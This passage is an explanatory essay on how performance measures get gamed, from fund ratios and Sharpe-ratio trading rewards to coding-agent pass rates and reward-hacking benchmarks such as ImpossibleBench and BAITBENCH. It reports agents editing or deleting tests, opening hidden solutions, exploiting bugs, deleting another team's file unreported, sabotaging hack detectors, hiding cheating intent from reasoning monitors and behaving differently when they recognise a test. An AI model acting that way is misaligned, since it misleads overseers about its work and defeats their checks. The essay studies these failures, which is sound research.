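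For modest risks, $\Theta$ is close to the average annual excess return minus $\rho/2$ times the annual variance (the square of the standard deviation). Each unit of variance therefore lowers the score by a fixed amount, as each wrong answer does under a fixed penalty. The full formula penalises a crash more heavily than this approximation does. With $\rho = 3$, the fund in the example scores 3.1% a year without the bet. With the bet, its long-run score is 0.5%, whereas the approximation would give 1.5%.

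### What the measure costs

Someone has to choose $\rho$, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one fund has an average excess return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 9.5% and 20%. By the approximation, the riskier fund scores higher when $\rho$ is 2 (5.5% against 4%) and lower when $\rho$ is 4 (1.5% against 3%). Rácz reports empirical estimates of risk aversion from 0.2 to 10, and says that the 2007 paper used values from 2 to 4.

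One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to set $\rho$ so that the benchmark is the best portfolio for someone without special information. This value is the benchmark's expected excess return divided by its variance, both measured on a logarithmic scale. For the index in the options example, it is $0.10/0.15^2$, or about 4.4. If $\rho$ is lower, a manager can raise the expected score just by borrowing to buy more of the index.

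The guarantee also depends on how the market prices risk. In the crash example with $\rho = 3$, the bet would raise the long-run score if buyers paid more than about 0.53% a month for the insurance, 1.75 times the fair price. An investor with that risk aversion would want the bet at that price. But if clients are more cautious than $\rho$ implies, the manager can still score well by selling insurance that the clients would not want sold.

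The measure also cannot detect a risk that has not yet materialised. After three years without a crash, the fund scores 6.8% with the bet, more than twice its score without it. The protection comes from the average score over all possible records, which falls to about 0.6% because a crash lowers $\Theta$ much more than it lowers the Sharpe ratio.

The measure also assumes that the reported returns are real. Managers can raise it by smoothing their reports, although Rácz says they cannot. A fund that gains 10% in one period and loses 10% in the next has the same final value as one that loses 0.5% in both. With $\rho = 3$ and a safe rate of zero, the first scores −1.5% per period and the second −0.5%.

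The doubt ratio, a related statistic that Rácz attributes to Brown and colleagues (2010), can help to catch smoothing. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to see no benefit in a fund's record. An extremely high value suggests that the returns are too smooth to be genuine. Brown and colleagues found ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of these 34. The doubt ratio would miss the crash bet, for which it is only about 10 before a crash.

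Paying managers is harder than ranking them. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no skill can game any payment scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can collect a substantial part of the fees intended for skilled managers even if clients delay payment, reclaim bonuses or impose penalties.

### Training an agent on the ratio

*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) shows how to find the policy with the highest Sharpe ratio. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Ordinary methods need a reward that adds up over steps, and ratios and variances don't add up this way.

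Their algorithm removes these obstacles one at a time. It squares the ratio and uses Dinkelbach's method to replace the division with a price on variance. The variance still depends on the policy's own average reward, so the algorithm substitutes a guess, $y$. Each step then has an ordinary reward,

$$r^2 - \kappa (r-y)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is one plus the square of the current ratio. The algorithm solves this problem for enough values of $y$ to cover every possible average, keeps the best policy, updates $\kappa$ and repeats until the ratio stops rising.

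The test problem has three states. The first policy that training finds earns 9, 5 and 4 in them, for an average reward of 6.17 and a ratio of 2.8. The final policy earns 5, 5 and 4. Its average is only 4.67, but its ratio is 9.9, because the only "risk" that training removed was the chance of earning 9. The final policy never earns more than the first in any state, and it spends slightly more time in the worst one, so any score that averaged an increasing function of reward would prefer the first policy.

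A policy with a constant reward has no variance. Ma and colleagues exclude such policies by assigning them a large artificial variance, but a policy with a tiny, almost constant reward could still have a very high ratio.

Trading agents more often use an approximation from 1998, the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much each new return changes a running ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) adopts it because the ordinary ratio exists only for a whole period, while an agent needs a reward at each step. If $z_t$ is the latest return's distance from the running average, in standard deviations, the reward is

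$$D_t = z_t - \tfrac{1}{2} S_{t-1} z_t^2.$$

This reward has the same weaknesses as the full ratio. It peaks at $z_t = 1/S_{t-1}$ and then falls. For daily returns and an annual ratio of 1, the peak is about 16 standard deviations above average, so the fall hardly matters. When the running ratio is negative, the second term becomes positive and rewards large movements in either direction, which encourages an agent to take more risk after losses. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) objects that the approximation also differs from the true ratio, and trains agents on the exact ratio over a whole run.

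### Evidence from trading agents

In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) trained agents to trade NASDAQ 100 shares using the differential ratio plus a penalty for deepening losses. One untuned agent, trained with a flat trading fee of 0.1%, replaced 19% of its portfolio each day at a cost of $200,000. When they trained and tested it with costs that rose with the size of each trade, it replaced 1% a day at a cost of $8,000. Its total return fell from 22% to 18%, but its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.8 to 0.9. The flat fee understated the cost of heavy trading, and this fault in the simulator could mislead an agent under any reward based on profit. Abbade and Costa also warn that tuning their agents for a higher Sharpe ratio could deepen the largest fall in a portfolio's value.

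A reward can resemble a ratio of return to risk without discouraging risk. In *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) set the reward to an agent's position multiplied by the latest price change and divided by the standard deviation of the last ten price changes. They measured how often each agent held a large position in a volatile market, as a percentage of the days on which it could have held one. This percentage was 40% for a conventional forecasting model that ignored volatility in training, and higher for six of the seven agents trained to maximise the average of this reward. The reward was divided by the market's volatility, which the agent's position did not affect, so doubling the position doubled the expected reward with no penalty for the extra risk.

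Hêche and colleagues got more cautious behaviour by having agents maximise their average result in the worst cases. For one algorithm, averaging over the worst 30% of cases cut the risky share from 61% to 13%. Average profit also fell, from 666 to 266.

Some designers treat a very high ratio as a warning. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) stops rewarding improvements once the annual ratio reaches 3. When *TradingAgents* (2024), a system of language models that debate trades, achieved a ratio above the expected range, its developers checked the agents' decisions for calculation errors. This check is sensible but cannot rule out luck or a risk that has not yet materialised.

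Abbade and Costa's agents traded only shares, and Hêche and colleagues' agents traded only gas futures, so these experiments could not show an agent learning to sell options. An agent might still imitate a sold option by buying as prices fall and selling as they rise.

### Beyond finance

The 2007 result is about investment funds, so applying it to other ratio rewards takes some inference. The idea that transfers most easily is to give each case its own value and average over a fixed set. If a help desk scored every ticket it received, with zero for a refusal, its agent would have no reason to refuse hard ones. The set must be fixed because even $\Theta$ would be easy to game if a fund could leave out bad months instead of having to report every month.

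The power function can also average speedups. If $x_t$ is a speedup instead of a return, the same calculation without the conversion to an annual rate gives the geometric mean as $\rho$ approaches 1 and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) when $\rho$ is 2. If every task originally took equally long, the harmonic mean equals the speedup in total time. The purpose of the score therefore determines $\rho$, without an estimate of anyone's risk aversion.

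The condition about managers without special information is harder to transfer. In finance, anyone can buy the benchmark, and market prices show what an unskilled manager can get by exchanging one risk for another, but no market sets a price for exchanging a hard ticket for an easy one. It is more practical to follow Goetzmann and colleagues' 2002 suggestion and compare managers who have high ratios with the best result that manipulation alone could produce. The constant reply that topped AlpacaEval allowed a comparison of this kind, though it showed what one trick could achieve rather than the maximum.

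## The share of tests passed and the share of runs that cheat

A fund that sells crash insurance can look good for years before the first crash. A computer program can look good in the same way, by passing every test its authors wrote and then failing on an input they didn't think of. A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Developers use tests to train and score coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. The basic score is the pass rate:

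$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}$$

Suppose an agent must write a program that recognises leap years, and the ten tests cover three leap years and seven ordinary ones. A program that always answers "no" already passes 70%. The agent can reach 100% honestly by writing the rule for leap years. It can also cheat by making the program answer "yes" only for the three leap years in the tests, or by changing the expected answers in the three failing tests to "no". Both shortcuts raise the numerator. Deleting the three failing tests instead shrinks the denominator, leaving seven passes out of seven. If the designer rewards only a full pass, the program that always answers "no" gets nothing, but all three shortcuts still get the maximum reward.

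*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark that gives agents these opportunities to cheat. The agent gets a folder containing a draft solution, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit any of these files. For each problem, the benchmark holds back 30% of the original tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The paper compares these held-out tests with two other ways to detect cheating, a check for edited test files and a language model that judges the agent's work. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added little. One reason may be that a program written without cheating can also fail a held-out test because of a bug.

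METR published counts from its own evaluations in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger and more varied set. One likely reason for the gap is that agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how often frontier models cheat.

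### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning such shortcuts in training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training process, where those cheats worked. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of episodes, its misaligned behaviour increased on all six evaluations. In one of them, the model tried in 12% of runs to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking.

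Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other changes, although the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that those changes depended partly on how the model interpreted its own cheating. Because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to such changes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

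Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

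### What the cheating rate divides by

To judge how far to trust a pass rate, evaluators increasingly publish a cheating rate, usually the fraction of runs in which the agent cheated. The choice of denominator can more than double this rate.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. When they weren't warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% honestly. The difference is 15.4 points, so about 15% of runs were dishonest passes. Kouremetis emphasises the share of passes that were dishonest, which is 37.1%.

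Kouremetis contrasts this with earlier audits that found far less cheating, including one by the American standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so it is fairer to compare it with the 15%, which is still about 50 times as high.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent cheated, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking programming problems from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which the researchers had altered an expected value in a test.

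If a test for the leap-year program wrongly lists 2023 as a leap year, a correct program fails it. The agent can pass by adding a special case for 2023 or by editing the test. It might also believe that the test reflects what the user wants, in which case it has misunderstood the instructions and isn't trying to deceive anyone. An honest agent can't succeed at an impossible task, so such tasks may produce more cheating than ordinary work does.

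### Planted shortcuts with automatic detection

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, kept the tasks solvable and added shortcuts that software could monitor. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives an agent a text game and a simulated file system. In single-player games such as Wordle, the agent may find a hidden file with the solution, or a bug in the game's code that lets it break the rules. In two-player games, it may find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that lets it insert text into what the opponent sees. The software records a hack when the agent opens the solution or the opponent's instructions, exploits the bug, or inserts text.

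Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model played every game in five series of three and could remember the earlier games in a series. They counted a series as hacked if the model hacked any game in it. On average the models hacked 17.2% of series, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average rate was 34.8% for exploiting bugs and 3.8% for inserting text.

Counting hacks by series instead of by game raises the rate. If a model had an independent 6% chance of hacking each game, it would hack at least once in about 17% of three-game series. The games were not independent, however. In a separate experiment with ten-game series of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

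In another experiment, most of the five models tested hacked more often as the games got harder. This can distort a second leaderboard score, the share of games won among those without a hack. If an agent hacks the hardest games and plays the easy ones honestly, the hard games drop out of the denominator and the score overstates how well it plays without hacking.

Automatic detection removes the need for a judge but doesn't reveal the agent's purpose. The leaderboard's instructions did not forbid opening other files, so an agent might open a solution out of curiosity. A weak player might make an illegal move by accident and trigger a bug. Roth and colleagues think deliberate exploitation is more likely, because models repeated their hacks and some wrote in their reasoning that they were cheating.

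*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to realistic terminal and coding tasks. It also tests whether a warning can prevent exploits that the warning's author did not anticipate.

### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) put shortcuts in the data that agents used to build predictive models, so taking one required neither a forbidden file nor a faulty test. The agents tried to get the best score on a public test set, and the researchers then checked each solution on a hidden set where the shortcut no longer worked.

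In one of the three tasks, several samples come from each source, or entity, such as a person or a device. The quantity to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a list of 50 measurements, $\beta$ gives their weights and $b_e$ is an offset specific to entity $e$. If the samples were electricity readings, the measurements might describe the weather, and the offset might be one household's unusually high consumption. The measurements contain no information about the offset. But the same households appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can predict a household's readings by averaging its earlier ones. The hidden set contains only new households, for which this doesn't work.

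In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test samples, with the same answers. In the third, the measurements are random and each answer is a coin flip. No method can score above 50% on average there without cheating, so the right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents 180 times, ten times for every combination of three tasks, three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions. Two language models judged each run. The reward-hacking rate, based on their verdicts, was 57.1% overall, with 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

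Half the runs included a warning against shortcuts such as leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. The rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four agents showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

Agents usually appeared to recognise the shortcut when they cheated. Prasad and colleagues had another model look for signs of this in runs that both judges had labelled as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found them in at least 88% of such runs. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment didn't reduce the cheating. They hacked in 40 of 71 runs with this instruction and 35 of 63 without it.

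The judges' definition of reward hacking did not match the rules that agents received. The basic instructions forbade using the public test answers, but a run that used them while comparing models could still count as honest if its final solution didn't depend on them. Averaging a household's earlier readings broke none of these rules, yet it counted as hacking because the result would not generalise. The method would be sensible for a company that only needed predictions for its existing customers. The 54.0% figure is stronger evidence of misconduct than the 60.2% because the agents in the 54.0% group had received a warning that covered the shortcut.

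### The range of published rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker's lowest published rate is 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and several in between.

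| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, though the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is better evidence of progress than a comparison with a rate from another benchmark, because both rates come from the same test.

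Gray Swan also counts failures other than tampering with scores. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Neither ImpossibleBench nor BAITBENCH would have measured this serious failure.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

A combined cheating rate depends on how much weight each set of tasks gets. For METR's two sets, adding up the runs gives 47 cases in 1,215, or 3.9%, while weighting the sets equally gives about 16%. Neither figure measures how often o3 cheats in general. The first is low mainly because METR ran HCAST more often, and the second treats two arbitrary collections of tasks as equally important.

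A model's rank can also change from one benchmark to another. Four models appear in both Hack-Verifiable TextArena and BAITBENCH:

| Model | Hack-Verifiable TextArena | BAITBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-lowest cheating rate of the four models on the games and the highest on the data tasks. Its rate also varied within the games, where it opened hidden solutions in 1.8% of series and exploited bugs in 36%. How often a model cheats depends as much on the opportunities, which differ between benchmarks, as on any general tendency to cheat.

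Kimi's low rate on BAITBENCH has another cause: it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Excluding those runs raises its rate from 20.8% to 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's.

Definitions of cheating also differ. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts any action outside a task's permitted scope or against its explicit rules as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that under this definition GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on AISI's cybersecurity tests, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the sample size as 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to about 60 and 37 runs.

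Small changes in wording can decide whether an action is cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "ability", on a computer that had a strong chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own thinking, and the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five is a small sample, but the change is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that the model took the original instruction to permit tools, although that would not explain why it didn't mention using one.

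The measured rate also depends on the judge. On BAITBENCH's coin-flip task, one judge labelled 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and the other 21.0%. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to review runs may miss some cheating. Hack-Verifiable TextArena reliably detects the shortcuts that its designers planted, but its rate excludes any others. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to pool results across studies whose protocols differ in such ways.

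### If the cheating rate became a target

Roth and colleagues suggest building planted shortcuts into training to detect and reduce hacking. A developer who rewarded a low cheating rate would then have another ratio to protect. If $c$ is the share of runs in which the agent cheats and $d$ is the share of those that the detector catches, the measured rate, ignoring false alarms, is

$$r = c \times d.$$

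Suppose the measured cheating rate $r$ falls from 20% to 5%. If the detector always catches cheating, the agent now cheats less often. But $r$ would also fall to 5% if the agent still cheated in 20% of runs and the detector now caught only a quarter of them.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) saw $d$ fall in training, as they report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks while another model read its reasoning and penalised signs that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down such intentions but went on cheating. A cheating rate that relies on a judge reading the agent's reasoning could fail in the same way, although their penalty was not one of the published rates.

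A warning can reduce cheating and also change its form. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest prompt reduced the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A detector that checked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

The judge may also be biased. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* describes case studies in which judges based on Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. Planted shortcuts avoid this problem because ordinary software can detect when an agent uses them. But an agent could learn to leave suspicious files alone without becoming less willing to exploit mistakes that nobody planted.

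An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that frontier models could often tell evaluations from real use. Recognition can raise the cheating rate by making cheating possible. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. A model that has learned that tests penalise cheating might instead behave well only when it suspects a test, and then $c$ would be low in the evaluation and higher in ordinary use. Better detection would not reveal this, because the model would rarely cheat during the test.

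Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot easily train on them, but an agent may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. A developer who trains against planted shortcuts can at least reserve some types for evaluation, for example by training on hidden solutions and testing on bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cheating rates on those two types were 1.8% and 36%, so a low rate on one does not imply a low rate on the other. The developer would also need to publish the share of tasks solved honestly, since an agent that attempts nothing has a cheating rate of zero.

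## Matched control conditions and how they can fail

A chatbot that warns users about 30% of dangerous requests may be detecting danger, or it may warn about 30% of all requests. A tester can find out which by giving it harmless requests that are otherwise the same. Psychologists developed this method, and discovered several of its pitfalls, in experiments on animals.

### A horse that needed its questioner

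In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans seemed to read, do sums and name the day of the week for a given date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed the abilities were real. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes tests that changed only whether the questioner knew the right answer.

| Test | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
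|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. They then repeated each sum with both men knowing the total. Pfungst eventually found that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk.

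Some of the controls let cues through. Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answer, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four dates. Pfungst also fitted blinders to stop Hans from seeing the questioner. The first pair was too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those right, compared with 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which would give Hans about 53% when he could not see the questioner. With larger blinders, Hans got 6% right when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could.

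Von Osten, who thought Hans could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly, ran his own control. He blocked the supposed sound by covering his mouth and nose or by putting ear-muffs on the horse. Hans got 19 of 20 such tests wrong, but all 28 right when von Osten thought the sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans answered some questions correctly with the sound blocked. Pfungst attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion. Von Osten knew which condition he was testing and what result he expected, and the horse was watching him.

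### The same events without control over them

Hans could serve as his own control because one card had little effect on how he answered the next. When the first condition changes how a subject responds to the second, the experimenter needs another subject. In a yoked design, two animals receive the same events at the same times, but only one can influence the events.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes the best-known example. The dogs in each pair received electric shocks equal in number and length. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, while its yoked partner's panel did nothing. A day later, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn it.

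In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church objected that yoking can produce a difference even when control has no effect. Suppose that shocks make rats stop pressing a lever, whether or not the pressing caused the shocks, and that half of all rats stop after two shocks and the other half after ten. One rat in each pair gets a shock every time it presses, and its partner gets a shock at the same moment. The first rat always stops, because it keeps getting shocks until it does. But if it stops after two shocks and its partner needs ten, the partner carries on pressing. Random pairing produces this combination in a quarter of pairs. Every rat with control would therefore stop, compared with three quarters of the yoked rats, and testing more pairs would not remove the bias.

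Schulz avoided this problem by using two identical copies of a small language model. The copies played a two-turn game, answering A or B each turn. One copy had a 90% chance of a reward after "B, then A" and a 10% chance after any other sequence. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. When both learned a new task, the copy with control improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected net reward.

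The yoking had matched the rewards but not the behaviour. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and their yoked twins in only 634, so the twins had practised different answers. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed both copies' answers in advance and gave both the same number of rewards, but the rewards followed the answers for only one copy. That copy again learned faster.

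Schulz also trained a third set of copies that learned nothing from rewards in the game. These copies later learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so most of the difference came from the benefit of having control and little from the harm of lacking it. Without this third condition, the experiment could not have separated the two explanations.

### Building a contrast score

Suppose a chatbot should warn people who plan to take two medicines that are dangerous together. The designer writes pairs of requests that match in length, tone and wording, except that one names a dangerous combination and the other a harmless one. The contrast score is either the ratio $h/f$ or the difference $h - f$, where $h$ is the share of dangerous combinations that get a warning and $f$ is the share of harmless ones that do.

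The designer should match requests on anything that could affect warnings but isn't part of the skill being measured. If the risky requests were longer than the controls, a chatbot could score well by warning about long messages. But matching can also remove part of the skill from the measurement, just as matching videos by duration removes any real preference for longer ones. If both requests in a pair mention the same dose, the score cannot show whether the chatbot notices a dangerous dose.

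Researchers can toss a coin to choose which request from each pair the chatbot sees on a given day, so that software updates and other changes affect both conditions equally on average. Any other difference between the medicines in the two conditions remains, because researchers can't randomly assign which medicines are dangerous. Neither the chatbot nor whoever judges its replies should see a label naming the condition. Otherwise a judge who expects warnings in the risky condition may read a vague remark as a warning.

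The choice between a ratio and a difference matters most when warnings become rarer. The table gives results for a chatbot before and after training, with 1,000 requests in each condition.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on risky requests | 300 (30%) | 60 (6%) |
| Warnings on harmless requests | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Ratio | 3 | 6 |
| Difference | 20 points | 5 points |
| Risky requests with no warning | 700 | 940 |

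The ratio doubles although the chatbot now misses 240 more dangerous combinations. It stopped giving 330 warnings, 240 on risky requests and 90 on harmless ones, or 2.7 to one. Dropping them raised the ratio because 2.7 is below the original ratio of 3. At a ratio of 6, the chatbot can raise its ratio further by dropping any group of warnings with fewer than six on risky requests for each one on a harmless request. The same process left the help desk with one password reset. The difference, by contrast, always gives a false alarm the same weight as a correct warning, and a designer who considers missed dangers worse can reduce the weight on false alarms.

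The ratio is also noisier than the difference. Chance could easily move the ten false alarms to between 4 and 16, which would move the ratio to between 15 and 3.75, but the difference only to between 5.6 and 4.4 points. However, the difference can look small when a behaviour is rare, even if its rate changes a lot. If an agent sabotages 0.1% of tasks in one condition and 1% in the other, the difference is only 0.9 points, while the ratio is 10.

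### Using a control to find a cause

Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads among agents show how much the choice of control matters. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a faulty test that an honest agent must fail. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 4% among those whose record held only honest work, and 7% among agents working alone.

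These records came from live teams, so the 90-point difference may not be entirely due to seeing the cheat. Records with only honest work may have come more often from problems where cheating was difficult. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied the number of accepted cheats in them.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 9.6 | 77 points |
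| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 2.2 | 52 points |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 3.4 | 41 points |

Seeing one accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. The effect was larger for terra than for luna when measured as a ratio, but smaller when measured as a difference. Luna's ratio is low because luna often cheated without seeing a cheat. A sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted was enough to cause this. Of the lone luna agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't read it.

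To test whether acceptance itself mattered, Vaid showed agents identical cheating code and changed only its recorded outcome. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an extra line showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Software flagged possible cheats, and language models then checked every flagged submission and a sample of the rest. The models were not told the condition, to guard against the expected result biasing their judgements.

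The experiments leave two explanations open. Acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why the label made a difference. Agents may also learn a working method from the code, which would explain why most of them still copied a cheat marked as rejected. A record of honest work is not a neutral control either. In another experiment, only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record cheated, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

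### When the contrast becomes the target

Vaid's agents were not rewarded for making the conditions differ. An agent trained with a reward for that difference can increase it by raising its score in the test condition or lowering its score in the control. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about pictures correctly when it can see the pictures and 50% when it cannot, because the wording often gives the answer away. If the reward is the difference between the two scores, the model can raise it from 20 points to 70 by answering every question wrongly when the picture is missing, without improving its answers when the picture is present.

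Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained models on a similar contrast. They had found that 67% of a model's errors on such questions came from misreading the image, so they added a term to its training based on the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi(o \mid q, I)}{\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the probability that the model gives its response $o$ to question $q$ when it sees the whole image $I$. The denominator is the probability of the same response when a mask hides much of the image, typically 60%. A high ratio suggests that the response depends on what the image shows.

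With a weight of 0.02 on the new term, the average benchmark score of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 47.9% to 49.9%, but at 0.04 it fell to 34.4%. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed at 0.02 and began to include words unrelated to the question in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this hacking, and point out that the term they maximised has no upper limit. Responses became more random with both the full image and the masked one, so training had damaged the behaviour in the target condition too.

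They then tried penalising randomness. Penalising it only in the masked condition delayed the larger model's collapse. Penalising it only in the full-image condition, or in both conditions, prevented the collapse. Penalising both gave the best score, 61.7%, compared with 58.8% for training without the contrast. At a weight of 0.04, however, even penalising both did not prevent a collapse.

### Protecting the control

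One repair is to let an earlier version of the agent produce the control result. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, taught models to write a short thought before predicting the next word in ordinary text. The reward for a thought is

$$\ln p(x \mid \text{context, thought}) - \ln \bar p(x \mid \text{context}),$$

where $x$ is the word that actually comes next, $p$ is the current model's probability for it and $\bar p$ is the probability from a control model that does not think first. If thinking raises the probability from 20% to 30%, the reward is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the current model also served as the control, it could raise the reward to $\ln 3$, or 1.10, by letting its prediction without a thought fall to 10%.

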